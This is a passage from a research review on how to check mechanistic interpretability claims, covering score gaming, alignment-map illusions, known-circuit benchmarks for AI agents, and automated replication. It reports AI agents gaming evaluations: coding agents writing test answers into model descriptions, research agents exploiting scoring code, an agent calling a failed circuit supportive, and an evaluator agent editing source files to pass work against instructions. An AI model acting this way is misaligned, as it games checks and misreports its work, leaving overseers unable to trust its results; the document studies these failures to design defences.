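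Gaming is deliberate when contributors submit a claim knowing that its score overstates what they understand. Other people often can't tell this from luck or over-optimisation, but they can still choose a remedy by asking why the score is high. Testing on new prompts corrects a lucky score, because the luck won't repeat, but it doesn't help when the score is high because the ablation was lenient, since the ablation will be just as lenient on the new prompts.

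### Raising a circuit's score without learning more

The easiest way to game an acceptance score is to add components. The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit, so a gate that tested only faithfulness would accept it. A minimality test should prevent this, but it can miss useless nodes that cancel, like the +1 and −1 pair described earlier. Niels and Iván add that the padded circuit still counts as minimal and complete even when the pair is slightly noisy, so that removing both nodes would improve the circuit. A contributor whose circuit contains one useless node could therefore get the circuit accepted by describing that node as two nodes that cancel.

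Contributors can also raise a circuit's score by choosing favorable experimental settings. The IOI circuit tends to score higher when researchers ablate edges instead of nodes, replace activations with averages instead of activations from other sentences, or test sentences that name the giver first. A contributor could try all eight combinations of these settings and report the highest score without changing the circuit.

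Percentages also depend on what counts as 0% and 100%. In the earlier example, using the fully ablated model as the zero point instead of a logit difference of zero raised the same circuit's score from 80% to 90%.

A weak reference at the top of the scale has a similar effect. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns the right name a probability of 0.505, which an intervention lowers to 0.5025. If only two names are possible, the logit difference has halved, so the intervention is scored as having a 50% effect although the model's answer hasn't changed. A contributor could produce many such effects by choosing prompts on which the model is nearly undecided.

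### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

A contributor who claims that a network stores a particular variable needs a rule, called an alignment map, for finding it in the activations. The map converts an activation vector into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between two runs, then uses the inverse map to convert the result back into an activation vector. The simplest map keeps each neuron as a coordinate. Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations, so each coordinate is a direction in activation space. A nonlinear map can bend the space in any reversible way.

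Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map from activations to coordinates, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves enough information to identify the input, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can give every input its own code. Swapping coordinates between inputs combines parts of their codes, and the inverse map can send each combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts, so the agreement between the network and the algorithm comes from the map itself.

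They also tested this on IOI, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times. With nonlinear maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. An acceptance test that allowed any map would accept the same explanation for a trained network and a random one.

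Some hidden tests would expose this. The map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. But Sutter and colleagues also found that their maps worked on unseen inputs of a familiar kind, so an ordinary held-out set might not have revealed the problem. The obvious remedy is to prefer simple maps, but they know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers debated the same question about probes years earlier and never settled it.

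#### The subspace-patching illusion

Limiting contributors to single directions rules out the nonlinear maps, but there is an older dispute about directions themselves. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a network with three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

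We can patch a run on input 1 with a run on input 5, along a direction that mixes the first two hidden units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would also give 5, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. The output changes because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second affects the output, even though the network doesn't normally connect these two units.

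Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes name order in IOI sentences, first in an MLP layer that seems to contribute little to the task, then in the residual stream. They removed the part of each direction that is causally disconnected from the output and repeated the patch.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
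|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its own, so Makelov and colleagues consider only the residual-stream direction a faithful representation.

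In their reply, Wu and colleagues objected to the word "illusion". They argued that genuine representations also contain a part that later weights ignore, so the check would reject explanations that everyone accepts. Their example was the third unit of the toy network. When they removed its disconnected part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8.

This example is weaker than it looks. The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. The 2023 paper describes the check as patching along the line that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length one, and the output is then 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, so the check doesn't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the toy example are artificial, because rotating the hidden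 units can swap the directions' roles. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence for either side.

The disagreement is mostly about which score to use. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 4% in the MLP layer. They consider this a null result because they have seen values around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, and three components that each shifted the logit difference by half would together change the answer. The MLP claim would have failed an acceptance test that required high interchange-intervention accuracy but passed one that required a 40% fall in the logit difference.

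#### Parasite features

A more recent case can't be dismissed for low accuracy. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. After the rotation, the map can apply any reversible linear transformation to two of the coordinates. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B when it added two-digit numbers. The new maps found one, and swapping it changed the model's answers as predicted on held-out sums.

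However, the model doesn't seem to use this variable. When the researchers removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model, though they caution that other components may have compensated. Their explanation is that the map connects a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one to an unrelated direction that shifts the answer by ten. They could also link the carry to shifts other than ten, which makes no sense as arithmetic. They also found a map for Pythia-1B under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that no competent model of English should follow.

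### Evidence of actual gaming

These results show that the scores can be misleading, not that anyone has gamed them. There is little direct evidence of gaming. The clearest case involves AI agents and concerns statistical models for tables of data rather than circuits.

In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to design models that predict well and are easy for another AI to understand. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model a printed description of each fitted model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The interpretability score was the share of questions it answered correctly. The agents worked with 43 of these questions, and the researchers kept another 157 for later. The researchers also told the agents not to simply write down the answers.

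Some of the resulting models did much worse on the held-out tests than on the original 43. Most did not show this gap, and among those the two scores were strongly correlated (0.65). When the researchers read the descriptions of the models that did much worse, they found that many contained answers to the original tests. This was most prominent in a run with Codex at its highest effort setting. The instruction alone didn't prevent it, and the researchers discovered it only because they had held some tests back.

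Haklay and colleagues warn that a system based on a language model may reproduce a published explanation of a well-known circuit from memory or by informed guessing. If the acceptance score rewards agreement with published work, such a system could pass without learning anything from its experiments.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examines research agents that can read and modify the program that scores their work, and reports that their exploits are often multi-step programs, not single actions. This evidence about research agents in general makes gaming of interpretability scores more plausible, but we can't infer from it how often that would happen.

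There seems to be no documented case of a person deliberately gaming a circuit score. That isn't very reassuring, because few projects have had an acceptance test worth gaming.

### Defences and their costs

Hidden tests prevent contributors from reciting answers, but repeated submissions weaken the tests. A circuit with a true score of 70% and a measurement error of 10 points has a 16% chance of passing an 80% gate on one try. With ten tries, each on new prompts, its chance of passing at least once rises to 82%. Reusing the same hidden prompts doesn't solve this, because the contributor can submit small variations and keep the changes that raise the score.

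A project could allow only one or two submissions per claim and report only whether the claim passed, but honest contributors would then learn little about what went wrong. A limit per contributor would be easier to enforce, but anyone who can start another agent could evade it. A limit per claim would require someone to decide when two claims are the same. Hidden prompts also have to differ from the public ones in the right way. For example, new names exposed the nonlinear maps for IOI, but new sums did not expose the carry variable.

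Several scores are harder to game than one if they have different weaknesses. The carry variable, for example, passes a test that changes it but fails one that removes it. If a bad claim has a 30% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has less than a 1% chance of passing all four. But a sound claim with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 66% chance of passing all four. The scores are also unlikely to be fully independent, and an automated method can optimise all of them at once if it has access to them.

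A strict rule can also exclude true claims. Suppose a project accepted a claim only if removing the claimed components harmed the model. This rule would reject the false carry variable, but it would also reject the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, because the backup heads make up for nearly all of the harm from removing them. Someone would have to notice the backups and make an exception.

**Size penalties** discourage contributors from submitting the whole model. A project could subtract half a point from a circuit's faithfulness score for each percent of the model's edges it includes. The full model, at 100% faithfulness, would then score 50, and a circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness with 5% of the edges would score 82.5. However, the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and contributors may respond by leaving out real parts of the mechanism. Backup heads add little while the main heads are working,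 so removing them from the circuit would raise its score. Penalising complicated alignment maps has the same difficulty, and the map that found the carry variable was barely more complicated than a rotation.

**Random baselines** show how much of a score the method would have produced anyway. For a list of components, the tester can use a random circuit of the same size. For an alignment map, the tester can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. On IOI, this test would have shown that the nonlinear maps' perfect scores were uninformative. It takes more compute than comparing circuits because the tester has to train a new map for every random network.

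A claim that beats a random baseline has still passed only a weak test. The published IOI circuit beat random circuits that were 90% as large as the model, but it failed all three strict statistical tests. A random network may also be too easy to beat if parasite features depend on directions that only training creates. For those features, a better control is a claim that nobody believes, such as the one about gender and plural verbs. If the same kind of map makes the absurd claim pass, then a pass for the plausible claim is little evidence for it. This control requires someone to invent absurd claims that are about as hard to fit as the real one.

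**Separating proposers from testers** means that someone else chooses the prompts, ablation, baseline and permitted maps, so the contributor can't pick the most favourable combination. Testing takes skilled people away from their own research unless software does it, and contributors who know the software's settings can optimise for them. A tester who gets credit for rejecting claims may also choose settings under which almost nothing passes.

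People can disagree about what a result means even after someone else reproduces it. Wu and colleagues repeated the subspace experiment and got nearly the same accuracy, but they rejected the original conclusion.

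## Testing contributors on circuits with known answers

Every acceptance test lets some false claims through, so the share of accepted claims that are false depends on who submits them. Suppose a test passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 80% of a contributor's claims are true, about 8% of those that pass will be false. If only 30% are true, about 44% of those that pass will be false. A project that knows how often a contributor is wrong can decide how much extra checking their claims need.

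Measuring a contributor's error rate requires questions with known answers. A project can use circuits that human researchers have already explained, or build networks that run a known algorithm. Published circuits come from real language models, but the published explanation may be wrong, and an AI agent may have read it during training. The known answers are more reliable for built networks, but these networks are tiny and differ from ordinary ones in ways that can affect the results.

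### Comparing an agent with published explanations

Haklay and colleagues tried the first approach in March 2026. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, and gave it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit, so it only had to explain them. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments, read the results and repeated this until it settled on an answer. It could inspect attention weights, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts an activation inside the network into scores for output tokens. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function without running any more experiments.

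The answer key came from published analyses of six tasks. The last column gives the score for assigning every component to the largest published group.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Score for always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 | 67% |
| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 | 50% |
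| Colours of objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 | 3 | 41% |
| Contents of boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 | 4 | 63% |

Another language model, GPT-5, judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published group description. The score was the share of components it matched to the right group. This test is easy when there are few groups. For Greater-than, the two published groups are the attention heads and the MLP layers, so an explanation might be matched correctly just because it made clear which kind of component it described.

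The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones but seldom matched them completely. A simpler system, in which Claude explained each component in a single pass from the results of a fixed set of experiments, did about as well. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve agreement with the published explanations.

### Why agreement with published work can mislead

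An agent can lose marks for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. This answer key included the Pythia head whose "previous-token" label fitted only 42% of text samples. Haklay and colleagues checked that label because the agent's experiments had not consistently shown the expected pattern.

They found a similar problem in the box task, where the model reads which object is in each box and must then name the contents of one. The published analysis labels 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but 28 of them attended most to that object in fewer than half of 500 examples. The output of one of the 40, head 24.5, favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The label may describe what the heads achieve together, but an agent would have had good reason to reject it for head 24.5.

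An agent can also get credit for a partly wrong explanation. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small identifies the recipient, but added that patching the head "doesn't transfer specific names". This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies whichever name it attends to. A judge choosing among six group descriptions could still match the explanation to the Name Movers, because no other description fits better.

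The score also does not reflect how a contributor reached an answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test whether its hypotheses held for other verbs, for three people instead of two, and for companies instead of people. The one-shot system could not do this, but it would get the same score as the agent if it reached the same conclusion.

#### Recall from training

Some of the agreement may have come from memory. When asked about the IOI circuit without tools, Claude named all 16 heads in five of the six groups, plus two heads in the duplicate-token group that are not in the published list. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit from memory.

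This was hard to detect from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. Neither system reproduced the published answers perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of them. For the box task, Claude said it didn't know of any published circuit, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one. Asking an agent whether it recognises a circuit therefore doesn't rule out informed guessing.

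Haklay and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning by corrupting the experimental results for IOI before Claude saw them. Each result became

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

where α sets the amount of noise. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 80% of its attention, and shuffling moves that weight to "store". With α at 0.7, Claude would see roughly 24% on "Mary" and 56% on "store".

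Accuracy barely fell until α passed 0.7, then dropped substantially for both systems. If Claude had only recited the published circuit, the noise would have made no difference, so the drop is good evidence that it used the experimental results. The drop doesn't show that Claude could have explained the circuit without its memory of the published one, because a system that used experiments to choose among remembered explanations would also do worse once the results became misleading.

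The stable scores at lower noise levels are also ambiguous, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have recognized the pattern despite the noise. In the example, the shuffled weight falls on a different word in each prompt, while the recipient's name gets about 24% every time, so a careful reader could still spot the pattern. Testing the agent on an unpublished circuit would avoid this ambiguity.

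### Networks built to run a known program

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does, and others average the values at selected positions, as an attention head does. Tracr translates each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and arranges the parts in layers.

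Tracr can compile a short program into a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x", the model's MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½. The role of each part is known because it comes from a particular line of the program.

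Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and its variables never share dimensions, as they often do in trained networks. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to recover the programs that such networks were compiled from, using only the weights. The model reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program. An agent could probably explain compiled networks with methods that would fail on trained networks.

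Making the networks more realistic can make their known answers inaccurate. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model so that its variables had to share a smaller residual stream. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each token's destination as a single number, whereas the original had used a separate dimension for each possible destination. The original program therefore no longer described the network exactly.

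Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to follow known circuits. Training penalised three things:

- wrong answers on ordinary inputs
- any difference between the new network and the known algorithm when researchers made the same interchange intervention on both
- any change in the output when researchers swapped activations outside the circuit

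Without the last penalty, components outside the circuit performed part of the computation. Training continued until the networks passed both kinds of swap test on every validation example. This produced a public collection of 86 small transformers, whose weights look much more like those of ordinary networks.

Even this answer key may be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues found that setting components outside the circuits to zero changed the outputs, but replacing them with their averages did not. One possible reason is that training allowed these components to add a constant to the residual stream, which only zeroing removes.

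The training can also make the networks unusually hard for some methods to analyze. Two gradient-based circuit-finding methods did poorly on InterpBench, where the gradients were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect scores. A contributor using such a method could fail on these networks and still do well on an ordinary language model.

### Testing agents on 84 known circuits

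Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned InterpBench into a test of explanations called AgenticInterpBench. It has 84 circuits with 163 components, and it leaves out IOI because models may remember it. The researchers traced each component back to the program and gave it a one-sentence description and one of five tags:

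- **Indicator:** detects whether a token has some property.
- **Mapper:** transforms the value at each position.
- **Combiner:** merges two or more signals.
- **Aggregator:** summarises several positions, for example by counting.
- **Router:** moves information from one position to another.

They also built an agent, HyVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain"). It receives the list of components and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it records observations, proposes a role and writes code for an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the result counts against the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to a total of three attempts. It sees the five tags only after it has finished testing.

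A component description earned 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Two language models scored the descriptions of components and of the whole task, and the researchers kept the lower of the two scores. On a sample of ten tasks, these scores agreed well with human ratings.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
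| Average score for component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

It is possible to get most tags right without running any experiments. In this benchmark, MLP layers are most often mappers and attention heads are most often aggregators, so guessing from the component type alone would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely better. The description scores are more informative, and even the best model averaged only 0.59.

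#### Where the explanations went wrong

The agents' first hypotheses usually followed from what they had observed. In a sample of 17 components, a rater judged that 94% of the hypotheses from each of the three stronger models followed fully from the observations, but only 41% of Qwen's did. A hypothesis that follows from the observations can still be wrong, so the later tests are still needed.

Those tests were often incomplete. In the network that tracks the proportion of "x" tokens, one agent correctly reported that the attention head computes a running fraction, but it also claimed that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens. The head attends equally to all the tokens so far and averages their marks. The agent planned to test its account by ablating the head and checking whether the fractions changed, but they would change under either account. Inspecting the attention weights would have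 revealed the mistake.

Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, scoring them 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans scored only 1.24. The raters often disagreed about the plans, so these scores are rough. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions miscounted because of the token that marks the start of the text. Better software tools might therefore reduce an agent's error rate without changing the underlying model.

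Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's score for component descriptions fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. The benchmark therefore measures, in large part, the quality of an agent's first guess.

A comparison with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, supports this. On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A project can use known answers to measure how often a contributor is right, but it has to look at the experiments to find out whether the contributor tested anything.

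### From small circuits to a language model

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary eight-billion-parameter language model, using a recently published circuit from other researchers that adds three numbers in prompts such as "12+30+25=". They picked ten components, intervened on each one, and then wrote the reference answers themselves. Four of the ten appear to carry the answer when viewed through the logit lens, but removing any one of them makes little or no difference.

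| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Average score | Score on the small circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Claude's run shows why testing matters. Claude first proposed that head 16.1 was one of the main heads carrying the third number to the end of the prompt. Ablating the head had no effect, so Claude rejected the hypothesis and suggested the head was a backup. It then ablated the two heads that normally carry this number, and ablating head 16.1 as well caused a large further drop in accuracy.

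Gemini had the best description score on the small circuits and by far the worst on Llama. It often treated the logit-lens signals as evidence that a component causes the answer, a mistake it apparently had less opportunity to make on the small circuits. A project that used the small-circuit benchmark to choose its most reliable contributor might have chosen Gemini.

The Llama result is a single case and doesn't give a precise error rate for any model. Even if the ten components were a random sample, eight correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The scoring also differed, because these descriptions were judged by a majority vote of three people. But the difference in scoring alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemini's.

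Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement, not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods which fail on InterpBench won't work on advanced language models. Their claim seems too strong for agents, since GPT-5.4 scored higher on Llama than on the small circuits. A project that excluded every contributor with a low benchmark score could lose useful ones. A low score is a reason to look at what went wrong, particularly if the failures were coding errors.

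The averages also don't measure how well agents find the right components, because both studies supplied them. Contributors to a shared project often have to find them on their own. The small circuits contain fewer than two components on average, so they rarely test whether an agent can recognise backups or follow a signal through several steps. InterpBench networks contain heads that play no part in the circuit, and a project could include some of these as decoys and count how often a contributor invents a role for them.

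Testing on known circuits is still a cheap way to catch unreliable contributors early. Running HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three commercial models, and most InterpBench networks took one to eight hours to train on a single graphics card. A project could therefore write new programs for each round of testing, so that agents couldn't recall the answers. It would need a fair number of programs, because a contributor who makes two mistakes on 20 components could have a true error rate between about 1% and 32%. It should also repeat the test whenever someone changes the agent's model, instructions or tools.

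Estimating error rates on large models requires more cases like the Llama circuit, with reference answers that are based on careful interventions and are too recent for the agents to have learned. Preparing those answers adds to the workload of the same experts the project is trying to help.

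## Re-running another contributor's experiments

A contributor who does well on known circuits can still submit a claim that depends on a bug. To check for one, someone has to go back to the code and data behind the claim and rerun the experiment.

### The order of checks

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the code run? | A script is missing, or a notebook won't open |
| Does it compute what the report describes? | The report gives the logit difference at the last token, but the code reads the token before it |
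| Do the numbers recur? | A correlation of 0.66 becomes 0.72 |
| Do they support the conclusion? | The circuit performs worse than nothing, but the contributor calls the hypothesis confirmed |
| Does the finding extend? | The effect disappears in a second model |

The order matters because a failure at one stage makes later results hard to interpret. If a finding doesn't carry over to a second model and nobody has checked the code, the finding may hold only for the first model or the code may have a bug. The fourth check is a partial exception, because a reviewer who sees that the reported numbers contradict the conclusion can send the claim back without running anything.

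### Re-running code and replicating an experiment

Suppose a contributor reports that patching an attention head closes 40% of the gap between two prompts, but their script reads the logits one token too early. Anyone who runs the same script will also get 40%. An independent replicator who writes new code from the written plan might get 22%, and both would have a reason to look for the cause of the difference.

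| Error | Re-running the same code | Writing new code from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files or broken software dependencies | Caught | Can go unnoticed |
| A reported number that the code never produced | Caught | Usually caught, but the cause is unclear |
| A bug | Missed, because the bug runs again | Caught unless the replicator makes the same mistake |
| An unreported choice, such as using only part of the data | Missed | Caught if the choice changes the result |
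| A flaw in the plan, such as replacement sentences that give away the answer | Missed | Missed |

Re-running a contributor's code usually takes less work than replicating the experiment independently, so it makes sense to do it first. A mismatch is also easier to interpret, because the code is the same. When an independent replication gives a different number, either side may have made a mistake, or both may have made defensible choices that the plan left open.

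A reviewer who sees only the paper can do neither kind of check. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who read only the text could not detect a set of completely fabricated experiments. Less serious mismatches seem common in work by AI agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that agents' experiments did not match their own plans in 18% of trials for Claude Code, 21% for Codex and 33% for Kimi Code. All three agents' papers also scored lower when reviewers could see the underlying files.

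### MechEvalAgent

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested whether AI agents can do this checking for mechanistic interpretability. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is a set of specialised agents built on Claude Code. It expects every submission to include:

- a **plan** with the goal, hypothesis and intended method
- a **report** of the results and conclusions
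- the **code**
- the **data**
- a **walkthrough** that explains the code

The plan lets the evaluator notice when a contributor has replaced the intended method, without saying so, with one that gives a better result. Human researchers rarely publish such a plan, so Bai and colleagues extracted the goals and methods of human-written projects from their papers. For projects by AI agents, they also supplied the original instructions.

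They tested the system on 30 research outputs, ten of each kind:

- **Replications**, in which an AI agent repeated published work, such as the IOI and Greater-than studies.
- **Open-ended projects**, in which an agent investigated a question without a known answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm.
- **Human-written repositories** from published interpretability research.

#### Checklists and the three-run rule

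MechEvalAgent answers up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each output, under three headings. Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the contributor reports any measure of uncertainty. Reproducibility covers whether the code runs, whether it is correct, and whether a second attempt gives the same results. Generalisability covers whether the finding holds for a new model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

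The same model makes the second attempt in a fresh session, without seeing the report, so it can't copy the answer. Another agent then compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%. The replicator can see the original implementation as well as the plan, so this test falls between re-running code and replicating independently.

Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. Like requiring a claim to pass several tests, this rule catches more problems but also rejects more sound work. When they used a majority vote instead, agreement with human experts rose to 89.4%.

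The generalisability test is lenient because the agent may try up to three alternative models or datasets and needs only one success. If the agent picked models at random and used all three tries, a finding that held for only half of all models would pass 88% of the time. The agent sometimes checked only whether the early layers of a new model played a broadly similar role, which the human experts considered insufficient.

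#### Agreement with human experts

Three experts, who spent an average of 2.2 hours on each output, filled in the same checklists. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of items under every heading. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 that they had missed.

The 80% agreement figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The checklists for the 30 outputs contain roughly 600 items in total. If each of the 87 failures is one item, the experts passed about 85% of the items, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The system caught 77% of the failures the experts found, which is better evidence that it works.

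It's less clear how many of the 51 further issues are real problems. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that most are real. But some reflect different readings of the checklist. When an agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, MechEvalAgent usually marked the copy as redundant and the experts usually did not. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 issues that only MechEvalAgent found.

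Bai and colleagues then tested two restricted versions of the evaluator, one that read only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. Both versions marked too many items as failed, especially those about replication and generalisability, which are hard to confirm without running anything. A text-only evaluator is therefore a poor substitute for the full system, but reading code can still reveal problems. Expert scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited AI reviewers with finding discrepancies between papers and their code, including a computational bias that one expert thought nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

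More than 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, but a single block of code that crashed or repeated earlier work was enough to count, so this isn't the share of findings that were irreproducible. Agents often hit such errors early and fixed them in the next block. More worryingly, none of the 20 outputs by AI agents passed the item on statistical uncertainty, compared with six of the ten human-written repositories.

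#### What the evaluator found

In the IOI replication, the logit difference of the agent's circuit was −4.2% of the full model's, so on average the circuit slightly preferred the wrong name. The agent nevertheless concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent remembered the published conclusion. The code ran and the number was in the agent's output, so only the fourth check, comparing the results with the conclusion, would reveal the problem.

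An agent studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's logits and the full model's. The replicator followed the plan, used the full dataset, and got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human expert found no problem. Running the original code again would probably have given 0.66, so this case is good evidence that replicators should do more than repeat the same commands. The corrected correlation was higher than the reported one, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to improve the score.

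A human-written repository on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its evaluations, one that trained probes and one that tested the method against attacks. Nobody could use the repository to check those results, though the main method could still be sound. Another human-written repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open because its file was missing closing brackets.

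The code also helped to correct an expert human reviewer, who had criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without a reason. MechEvalAgent found that the code switched models only if the first one failed to load.

The experts found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 for the whole task, but an expert noticed that the number came only from the translation examples.

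#### Limits of the comparison

All three experts were authors of the study, and each output had only one assessor. We therefore don't know how often two experts would have agreed, or whether 80% is high or low compared with that rate. The experts based their quality ratings on one of the three automated runs.

Claude Code was the only evaluation agent. Running it three times can average out random variation in its judgements, but won't remove a consistent bias. Bai and colleagues noticed that the evaluator was biased against giving negative feedback. When a checklist item was ambiguous, it tended to choose the reading that let the work pass.

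#### An evaluator that edited the evidence

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes modified the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. If an evaluator fixes a bug and then reports that the code runs, its report hides the original failure. MechEvalAgent also sometimes changed code that it was supposed to copy exactly, or ran selected functions instead of the whole program.

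Bai and colleagues restricted the evaluator's access to files, tightened its instructions and used version control to detect changes. They report that the stricter instructions nearly solved the problem, but that the evaluator still sometimes makes forbidden changes. A shared project would do better to rely on access controls than on instructions. It could make the submitted files read-only for the evaluator, give the evaluator a separate copy to work on, and compare the two afterwards.

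### Errors that a producer and a checker share

Replication catches a mistake only if the replicator doesn't make the same one. Suppose 100 claims contain a coding mistake. If the replicator repeats the mistake 5% of the time, five of these claims will appear to replicate, and if it repeats the mistake half the time, 50 will. Re-running an experiment with the same model in a fresh session removes the memory of the first attempt, but the model may still misread an ambiguous plan in the same way.

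No one seems to have directly measured how often independent contributors make the same mistakes about mechanistic claims, but software engineers have studied a similar problem for decades. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, so humans as well as AIs can make the same mistakes when working independently.

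In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. They tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

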